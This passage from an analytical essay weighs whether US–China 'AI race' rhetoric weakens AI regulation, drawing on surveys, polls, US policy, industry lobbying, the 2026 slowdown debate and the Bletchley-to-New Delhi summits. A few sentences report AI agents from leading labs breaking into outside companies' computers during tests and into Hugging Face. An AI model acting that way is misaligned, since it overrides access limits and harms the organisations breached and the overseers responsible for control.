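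The same governments speak differently at home. Trump has described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The computer scientist Wen Gao called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Politicians evidently choose their words for their audience, so the G20's polite wording is weak evidence of what its members believe.

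The G20 documents show that a government can use race language at home and still sign a cooperative text abroad. The G20 adopted its AI principles in 2019, when Trump was president and his administration had already labeled China a strategic competitor. But the principles are non-binding, so signing them committed governments to little. Turobov notes that the G20 has barely examined who owns AI systems and who profits from them, where agreement would require larger concessions. He argues that the documents will constrain what members can do later, but he doesn't give a case in which a member changed a policy because of a G20 text. Negotiating drafts would be better evidence than the finished documents, because they could show whether a delegation removed a commitment for fear of helping a rival.

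### An experiment on arms race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of arms race messages on opinion in a 2018 survey published by GovAI (2019), a research center then at Oxford. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults and matched them down to a representative sample of 2,000. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group of 510 read nothing else, and the others each read one of three messages, assigned at random:

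- The nationalist message argued for much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a US security official that compared China's program to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, with proper management, could do good for the world.

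Respondents then rated two statements. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. GovAI's weighted tables give these results, with the remaining respondents neutral or unsure:

| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree | Invest more in military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
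|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on views about military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27%, which is the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. GovAI's *Executive summary* more helpfully describes the change as a slight decrease.

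Even that effect may be due to chance. The common-humanity message contained the same warning and had no detectable effect, so the result seems to depend on the closing quotation. Three messages and two statements also make six comparisons, so even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance. But groups of about 500 people are too small to rule out modest effects, because a gap of up to about six points between two groups could easily be chance.

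Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared arguments about how to respond to a race, and the failure of the nationalist message does not show that race language is harmless. To test the frame itself, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that read about the same American and Chinese investments without the words "arms race".

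The experiment gives better evidence on whether people treat racing and cooperating as alternatives. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between support for more military AI and support for cooperation with China, so people who wanted the first were hardly less likely to want the second. Most of these respondents apparently did not see agreement as a loss, whereas the framing explanation for weak rules requires that people who think in terms of a race do.

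### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Americans have since become much more familiar with AI, and pollsters now ask them directly about the trade-off between leading and regulating. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults conducted in June 2026, found that 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this (54% to 34%). Another 22% of adults said that it was not too important or not important at all. Asked which country was ahead, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, and a third were unsure.

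Wanting to lead in AI does not seem to make people oppose rules. When the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, also reports a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters. Most of them supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, but most also preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. As in 2018, many people wanted both the lead and the rules.

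Some of the other polls come from groups with a stake in the answer. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and writers that campaigns on AI and copyright. The emphasis of poll results also depends on the question asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public and the White House were aligned, "at least for now".

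These polls count against the idea that fear of China has turned the American public against regulation. They are weaker evidence about how the race frame affects opinion, because Change Research presented the trade-off with China to every respondent. It could have measured the effect of mentioning China by leaving it out of the question for a randomly chosen half. Another recent survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposed regulations that varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote them, and whether they were national or international. The survey did not vary whether a rival country was mentioned, but researchers could easily add this to the same design.

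### The missing evidence about rules

Even a large effect on voters would not show that the race frame changes rules, because officials and legislators write the rules and may respond to different pressures. They do hear race language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed the US "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identified "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI, as one of the shared beliefs in the discussion. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, told one hearing that something needed to be done, but cautioned against adopting regulations like China's. Transcripts can show that legislators heard this argument, but not whether it changed what they did.

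*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues directly that the arms race rationale undercuts international coordination, and cites scholars who think that similar framing shapes regulation in China. One of them, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, says that China's lenient rules may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones. But a government that regulates its companies lightly to help them compete would have the same motive even if nobody used the word "race". Her example therefore fits the explanation that rivalry shapes regulation at least as well as the explanation that race language does.

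The order in which governments change their language could help show whether they are reacting to each other's words or to other events. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how each side described the other. It found that the rivalry took shape on one side first, then the other. This would fit Arbel and Tokson's supposition that hostile words from one government provoke the other, but a government may also have been reacting to tariffs, arms sales or export controls. The documents concern the rivalry as a whole rather than AI, and a change in how officials describe a rival does not show that the rules they accept have changed.

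A convincing test of the third claim would need to study officials. Researchers could give them all the same draft agreement and the same facts about Chinese and American AI, but describe the situation to half of them as a race and to the other half as a shared danger. They could then compare which half would accept more inspection or stricter limits.

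## How the United States uses the race with China in AI policy

The Trump administration made the race frame official policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The president's advisers on science (Michael Kratsios), AI (David Sacks) and national security (Marco Rubio) signed the introduction. They call the plan a "roadmap to victory" and present deregulation, exports and diplomacy as ways to beat foreign rivals.

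### The 2025 Action Plan and what followed

The White House argues that American companies must be free of red tape to keep their lead. It tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. It also tells them to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funding, although it promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

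The funding threat followed a defeat in Congress. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban's supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments from a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri describes the funding threat as a way to achieve a similar effect without the ban. In December 2025, Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

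States have kept passing laws anyway. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a New York law with similar duties takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws apply to the same companies that are expected to win the race for the United States. But disclosure and audits burden a company much less than a limit on what it may build, so the passage of these laws isn't evidence that stricter ones could pass too.

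The White House wants to sell American chips, models, software and standards as a package to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that countries will otherwise turn to rivals. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order promoting such exports. Janet Egan of CNAS sees this as a change of strategy. Biden had tried to protect the American lead mainly by restricting chip exports. Before the order, Trump had already scrapped Biden's worldwide rules on chip access and announced large AI deals with Gulf states.

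The race language may make these sales harder. Chilukuri points out that allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that publicly demanding "dominance" does little to reassure them. The plan gives them another reason to worry by recommending tariffs on partners that sell adversaries what the United States refuses to sell.

Under a heading about countering Chinese influence in international bodies, the White House criticizes AI proposals from the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and others. It objects to burdensome regulations, to vague codes of conduct that promote cultural agendas it considers un-American, and to Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last complaint concerns China. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* also concludes that the administration seems more annoyed by the regulations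 and codes of conduct than by Chinese influence.

The administration has since defended this position in public. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the leadership argument, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

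The Action Plan contains some safety policy. It asks government scientists to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and calls for investment in research on controlling AI. The plan justifies the tests partly on the grounds that America leads in AI, so dangers that appear first in American models will probably appear later in foreign ones. Its race frame therefore allows safety measures when the danger can be described as a matter of national security.

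### Who promoted the race, and why

Transformer investigated how technology companies spread the race frame in Washington. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had been trying to win over the Chinese government two years earlier, warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

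Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the same argument in 2024. The bill would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses. The campaign may have influenced him, but his explanation does not show that it did.

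OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the AI Action Plan. It cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, buy more AI for the government, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The finished plan pleased many in the industry. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the chief executive of the software company Box praises its goal of winning the race and its removal of roadblocks.

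Companies also use the frame to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden's officials mostly agreed with Anthropic, and Trump's have moved closer to Nvidia. So the belief that America must beat China doesn't by itself explain which policy a government chooses.

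Many people who use the frame are probably sincere, and Transformer accepts that some have legitimate concerns. Biden's officials had little to gain commercially from export controls that cost American companies sales. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged America to win, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Critics can see a financial motive for the essay in that fund, but someone who believed the essay's forecast might also make those investments.

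The investigation is good evidence of who made the argument and who stood to gain from it, but weaker evidence that the argument changed decisions. It is also not independent of the academic criticism of the race frame, because it draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Transformer's editor and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the first scholars to warn about race rhetoric.

### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

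In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race toward decisive and lasting dominance a fiction, and warns that Americans could make it come true by acting on it. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he says it is plausible that AI will eventually let whoever leads keep that lead indefinitely. But he doubts that China is trying to reach that position first.

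Chinese policy documents mostly support him. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy, and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more literally as "general-purpose" AI, which sounds less like the end point of a race.

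The Chinese government's actions also suggest that it is not racing to build AGI. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project, which a serious state-led attempt would probably require. It has also imposed binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers these rules quite heavy-handed, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites his finding that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

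The spending gap between the United States and China is large but hard to interpret. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but this compares one startup's fundraising with the main backer's investment in the most famous American one. National totals are more useful. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, but these figures leave out government money, which matters more in China.

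Chinese companies may also be spending little because of what they can get rather than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, they might spend much more once they had better chips. Many Chinese scientists also differ on how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will require machines that act in the physical world.

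The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have announced similar ambitions. China's leaders are competitive too. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 rules before the rules took effect. Outsiders also know little about private discussions in Beijing, and a government would be unlikely to disclose a secret superintelligence project in a five-year plan.

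China competes hard in AI and some of its companies want AGI, but there is little public evidence that the state is racing toward superintelligence. Even so, it might not agree to slow down. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the United States as running sprints and China a marathon. In his account, Chinese authorities take many of AI's dangers seriously, but think that Americans who fear losing control of their own systems should slow the development of those systems themselves. China could therefore undermine an American slowdown just by continuing as before.

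### Trading regulation for speed

Supporters of the Action Plan see deregulation as the way to win. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* treats the freedom to innovate and invest as the key to beating China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks this reasoning, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Under it, a country gives up safety rules to go faster and expects to write better ones from a position of strength after it has won.

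Abiri thinks the race frame makes this trade look patriotic by presenting it as a question of national survival. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style regulations. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine America's lead.

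Abiri argues that the trade makes sense only if a short-term gain in speed produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first makes the country safer overall. He tests these assumptions without disputing that China is a rival.

On the first, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Rivals catch up quickly because training gets cheaper, companies publish their models, and researchers change jobs. These figures are almost two years old, and votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of military or scientific ability. Supporters of deregulation can also reply that a country only months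 ahead could lose its whole lead to one long safety review. Abiri answers that such a lead is not worth permanent risks, unless a few months of superiority would be decisive.

His evidence that rules need not slow developers is weaker. British financial regulators reduced approval times by 40% for companies that tested new products under their supervision. American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave them more money and set deadlines. These examples show that good regulators approve products faster than bad ones, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. A survey he presents as early evidence about AI rules is about investors in digital assets. He also uses Baidu's six-month wait to show that China regulates AI, but by his own account six months is a long time in this field.

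The third assumption matters most, because even a rule with serious drawbacks may be worthwhile if racing makes a country less safe. Abiri expects deregulation to bring more AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Developing such AI first does not protect a country from these dangers. Events in 2026 supported him on this point, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leaders in the supposed race, were among the AI agents that broke into outside companies' computers during tests. But American rules cannot protect Americans from a dangerous foreign model, which is one reason to want international rules as well.

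### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Zvi Mowshowitz emphasized in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories were asking for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown.

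They blamed competition for the lack of a way to slow down, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma. But people who ask for a way to slow down together sound more like players in a stag hunt, who prefer to cooperate as long as the others do.

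The government had already slowed American companies when it saw a specific danger, so it did not treat every delay as a gain for China. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and controlling AI well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

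A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive joined in, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably. This was a change for Altman, who had once cited the race with China to ask for money, and for Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority.

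Amodei still treated AI as a race, however. He said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing the American lead, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. That condition makes his proposal easier to defend in Washington but harder to turn into an international agreement, because China would have to accept permanent second place. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

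Trump answered the call for a slowdown by citing the race with China. Asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said the United States was leading, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever won the race "wins". He also said he would "put guardrails" in place. The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also accepted the need for guardrails but warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the president's instincts were right.

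Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would overcome a rival's strengths in manufacturing, energy and engineering. Trump's answer does not resolve these questions either.

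Other critics distrusted the companies more than they feared China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump foolish for rejecting regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

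David Sacks also attacked Anthropic's motives, but he argued for deregulation. In October, Congress was circulating a safety bill, written by Anthropic, that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported his objection that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups. His objection was much narrower than the claim that any rule would help China, because he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

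In November, Amodei proposed a fuller set of laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, and host independent evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described the response outside Anthropic as chilly.

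The charge has some merit, since a large company can afford audits and delays more easily than a small one. But Anthropic would also have to obey the rules, and a self-interested proposal can still reduce a real danger. Sacks has interests of his own. Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among the companies he has invested in.

### Self-interest, rivalry and framing in American policy

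Self-interest and a general dislike of regulation explain much of the deregulation at home. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump repealed it on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A week later, Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, although the decision to repeal the order predated the model's release. Companies and officials have also pointed to China to defend other measures, such as looser copyright rules, many of which would suit the industry even if China had no AI companies.

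Rivalry with China better explains why Washington won't slow down on its own than why it would oppose every joint rule. Chinese models are close enough that any president would worry about losing the lead, and even critics such as Bauschard accept that America cannot stop alone. But rivals can still agree on some rules. Hine and Floridi (2025) argue in *Winning the AI Race?* that the two countries depend on each other so heavily for semiconductors and rare earths that some cooperation may be unavoidable, whatever their leaders say.

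The effect of the race frame is harder to isolate. Biden and Trump both wanted to beat China but differed on safety reporting and chip exports, so the frame did not determine their policies. But it did affect how people had to argue for a policy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Even Amodei had to promise that America would stay ahead when he argued for a slowdown.

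That requirement is a bigger obstacle to international rules than to domestic ones. A politician can defend a safety test as a way to protect America's lead, but would find it much harder to defend a treaty that holds both countries to the same limit. The frame may also weaken supporters of such limits in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said its opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. American race language could make Chinese restraint less likely in this way, though one remark is thin evidence.

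## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four international summits on AI since 2023. Each produced a non-binding declaration, and safety takes up less and less space in them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri blames competitive thinking for reducing international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle", and quotes the speech that JD Vance, the US vice president, gave at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summits are a good test of that view because many of the same countries returned, while their governments, the hosts and the language about an AI race changed.

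### The four texts

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the aim was to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, support international safety research, and write policies according to risk, though these could differ from country to country. Governments were also to consider the merits of a "pro-innovation" approach.

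Only ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul on May 21, 2024: the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and supports creating government safety institutes. In it, the leaders also promise to promote "democratic values", which Beijing would have found awkward to endorse. China was also missing from the 27 countries whose ministers issued a statement the next day.

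The same page of "The World and Japan" Database lists India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among those countries, so the ministers' group extended well beyond American allies.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement of February 2025, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories concentrated on access to AI, jobs, energy use and development. Some of them launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. In the one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", a much narrower concern than catastrophic harm.

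The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most endorsers. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press counts vary because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on February 21 and 91 three days later.

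Those countries accepted very few obligations. They mostly "take note of" projects such as a charter for spreading AI resources, a collection of successful AI uses for others to copy, and a shared library of testing tools. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. In the passage on security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

A count of words in the four declarations, leaving out titles and lists of signatories, gives a rough idea of how the subject changed:

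| Summit | Endorsed by | US | China | Britain | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" or "risks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 | 18 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | 12 | 4 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries and 2 organizations | No | Yes | No | 6 | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and 2 organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

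The Seoul declaration is much shorter than the Bletchley one, so safety was at least as prominent in it. Safety became much less prominent after Seoul. Words such as "secure" and "trustworthy" partly replaced "safe", but the New Delhi signatories mention no danger comparable to those that worried governments at Bletchley.

None of the declarations refers to a race between countries but, as with the G20's documents, that is weak evidence about the race frame's influence. Officials' statements and actions around the summits are better evidence.

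### The refusals in Paris

Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that the United States leads in AI and intends to stay ahead, and that the most powerful systems will be built in America with American chips. He invited other countries to become partners and copy America's light regulation.

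The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a three-way rift over AI, which is more complicated than a race between two countries. Vance did not mention China in the first seven minutes of his fifteen-minute speech. He criticized two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies.

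In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance later accuses authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. DW reported his warning that partnering with cheap suppliers meant chaining a country to an "authoritarian master". Vance was using the language of rivalry to tell countries whose technology to buy. His main arguments against regulation were that it would kill a young industry, favor established companies over startups, and restrict speech.

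The United States gave no reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, according to the Law Gazette. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the wording on diversity and inclusion was partly to blame. The statement also supports human rights, gender equality, less concentrated markets and UN talks on AI governance. The Trump administration could have objected to any of these for reasons unrelated to competition with China.

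Britain explained its refusal to sign, though not very clearly. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions" about national security. In a letter that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated this almost word for word and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. BusinessCloud quotes the prime minister's office as saying, "This isn't about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

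Britain's explanation is less convincing because it later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is even vaguer about global governance and contains almost nothing on national security. Perhaps ministers thought that a list of voluntary projects could do no harm. They may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington in Paris. The two governments made the same choice both times, but that does not prove this was Britain's motive.

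The American change of position, from refusing the Paris statement to signing the New Delhi one, is more revealing. Trump was president and China was the rival at both summits, and the administration's race language had grown stronger with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Paris statement was no more binding than the New Delhi one, so signing it would not have placed the United States under a limit that China escaped. But the New Delhi statement left out the Paris passages on human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN. The change therefore fits an objection to particular policies better than a fear of falling behind. The administration also did not object to joint statements in general. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed one on a pro-growth approach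 to AI in June 2026.

### Why the agenda changed

The move away from safety began before Trump returned to office. At Bletchley, governments had expected to hold further "AI Safety Summits". By May 2024, the leaders in Seoul were calling the next one the "AI Action Summit". Joe Biden was still president, and DeepSeek would not release its R1 model for another eight months.

The change of host is a simpler explanation for much of the Paris agenda. President Emmanuel Macron built the summit around innovation, investment, the environment and wider access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. DW reported that he also wanted to cut red tape, although he defended regulation as necessary for trustworthy AI. A French leader who wants investment may well fear losing a race, but that is a worry about France's place in the world economy, and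 he can have it without believing that either America or China must dominate.

Vance spoke on February 11, too late to affect the Paris statement. EU governments began voting on whether to endorse it on February 5, and all had voted in favor by the next evening (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). A day later, the Council circulated the text for adoption with only a minor change to its title (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

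R1 is little better as an explanation, because it came out on January 20, 16 days before the EU vote opened and long after the summit was named. It could have made delegates more anxious about competition or sharpened Vance's warning about cheap suppliers. Trump took office on the same day, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of the two events.

Changes of government explain the American and British refusals to sign the Paris declaration better than they explain the summit's agenda. Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Trump's rejected the next declaration within weeks of taking office. Britain's new government, elected in July 2024, was promoting AI as a source of economic growth. But neither country hosted the Paris summit and, judging by the timing, neither caused its turn toward action and access.

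Industry pressure is harder to date because companies were lobbying throughout the period. They were certainly prominent by the New Delhi summit. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes a "$200 billion boost" for India and technology executives mixing with heads of state. Many companies would also have wanted the reference to industry-led measures. This does not show that companies got the safety language removed, since a host trying to attract investment has its own reasons to leave out alarming passages.

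Demands from developing countries are the best explanation for the emphasis on access. New Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South, and many of the countries that endorsed its declaration had not been at Bletchley. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations for UN talks in 2026, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. If governments had the same priorities earlier, a summit open to more of them would probably have shifted toward access even without a race between America and China. Access need not replace safety, however, and the Bletchley signatories had promised to work on both.

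Bletchley is also the best evidence that rival states can still endorse a common statement about danger. Two weeks before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Both countries then endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm, which was easy to do because neither had to slow down or admit inspectors. Abiri's word "toothless" therefore applies to Bletchley, which had the most safety language, as well as to the summits with the least. Abiri could answer that competition was already keeping governments from agreeing to binding rules in 2023. That may be true, but competition that was present from the start can't by itself explain why the summits' subject changed later.

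Race language could still have influenced the New Delhi declaration. After Paris, India knew what the Trump administration disliked in such statements, and the declaration avoided most of it. Earlier drafts could show whether Indian negotiators removed passages to get an American signature, and whether American officials asked for the cuts because of China or because they opposed regulation anyway.

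### What the summits left behind

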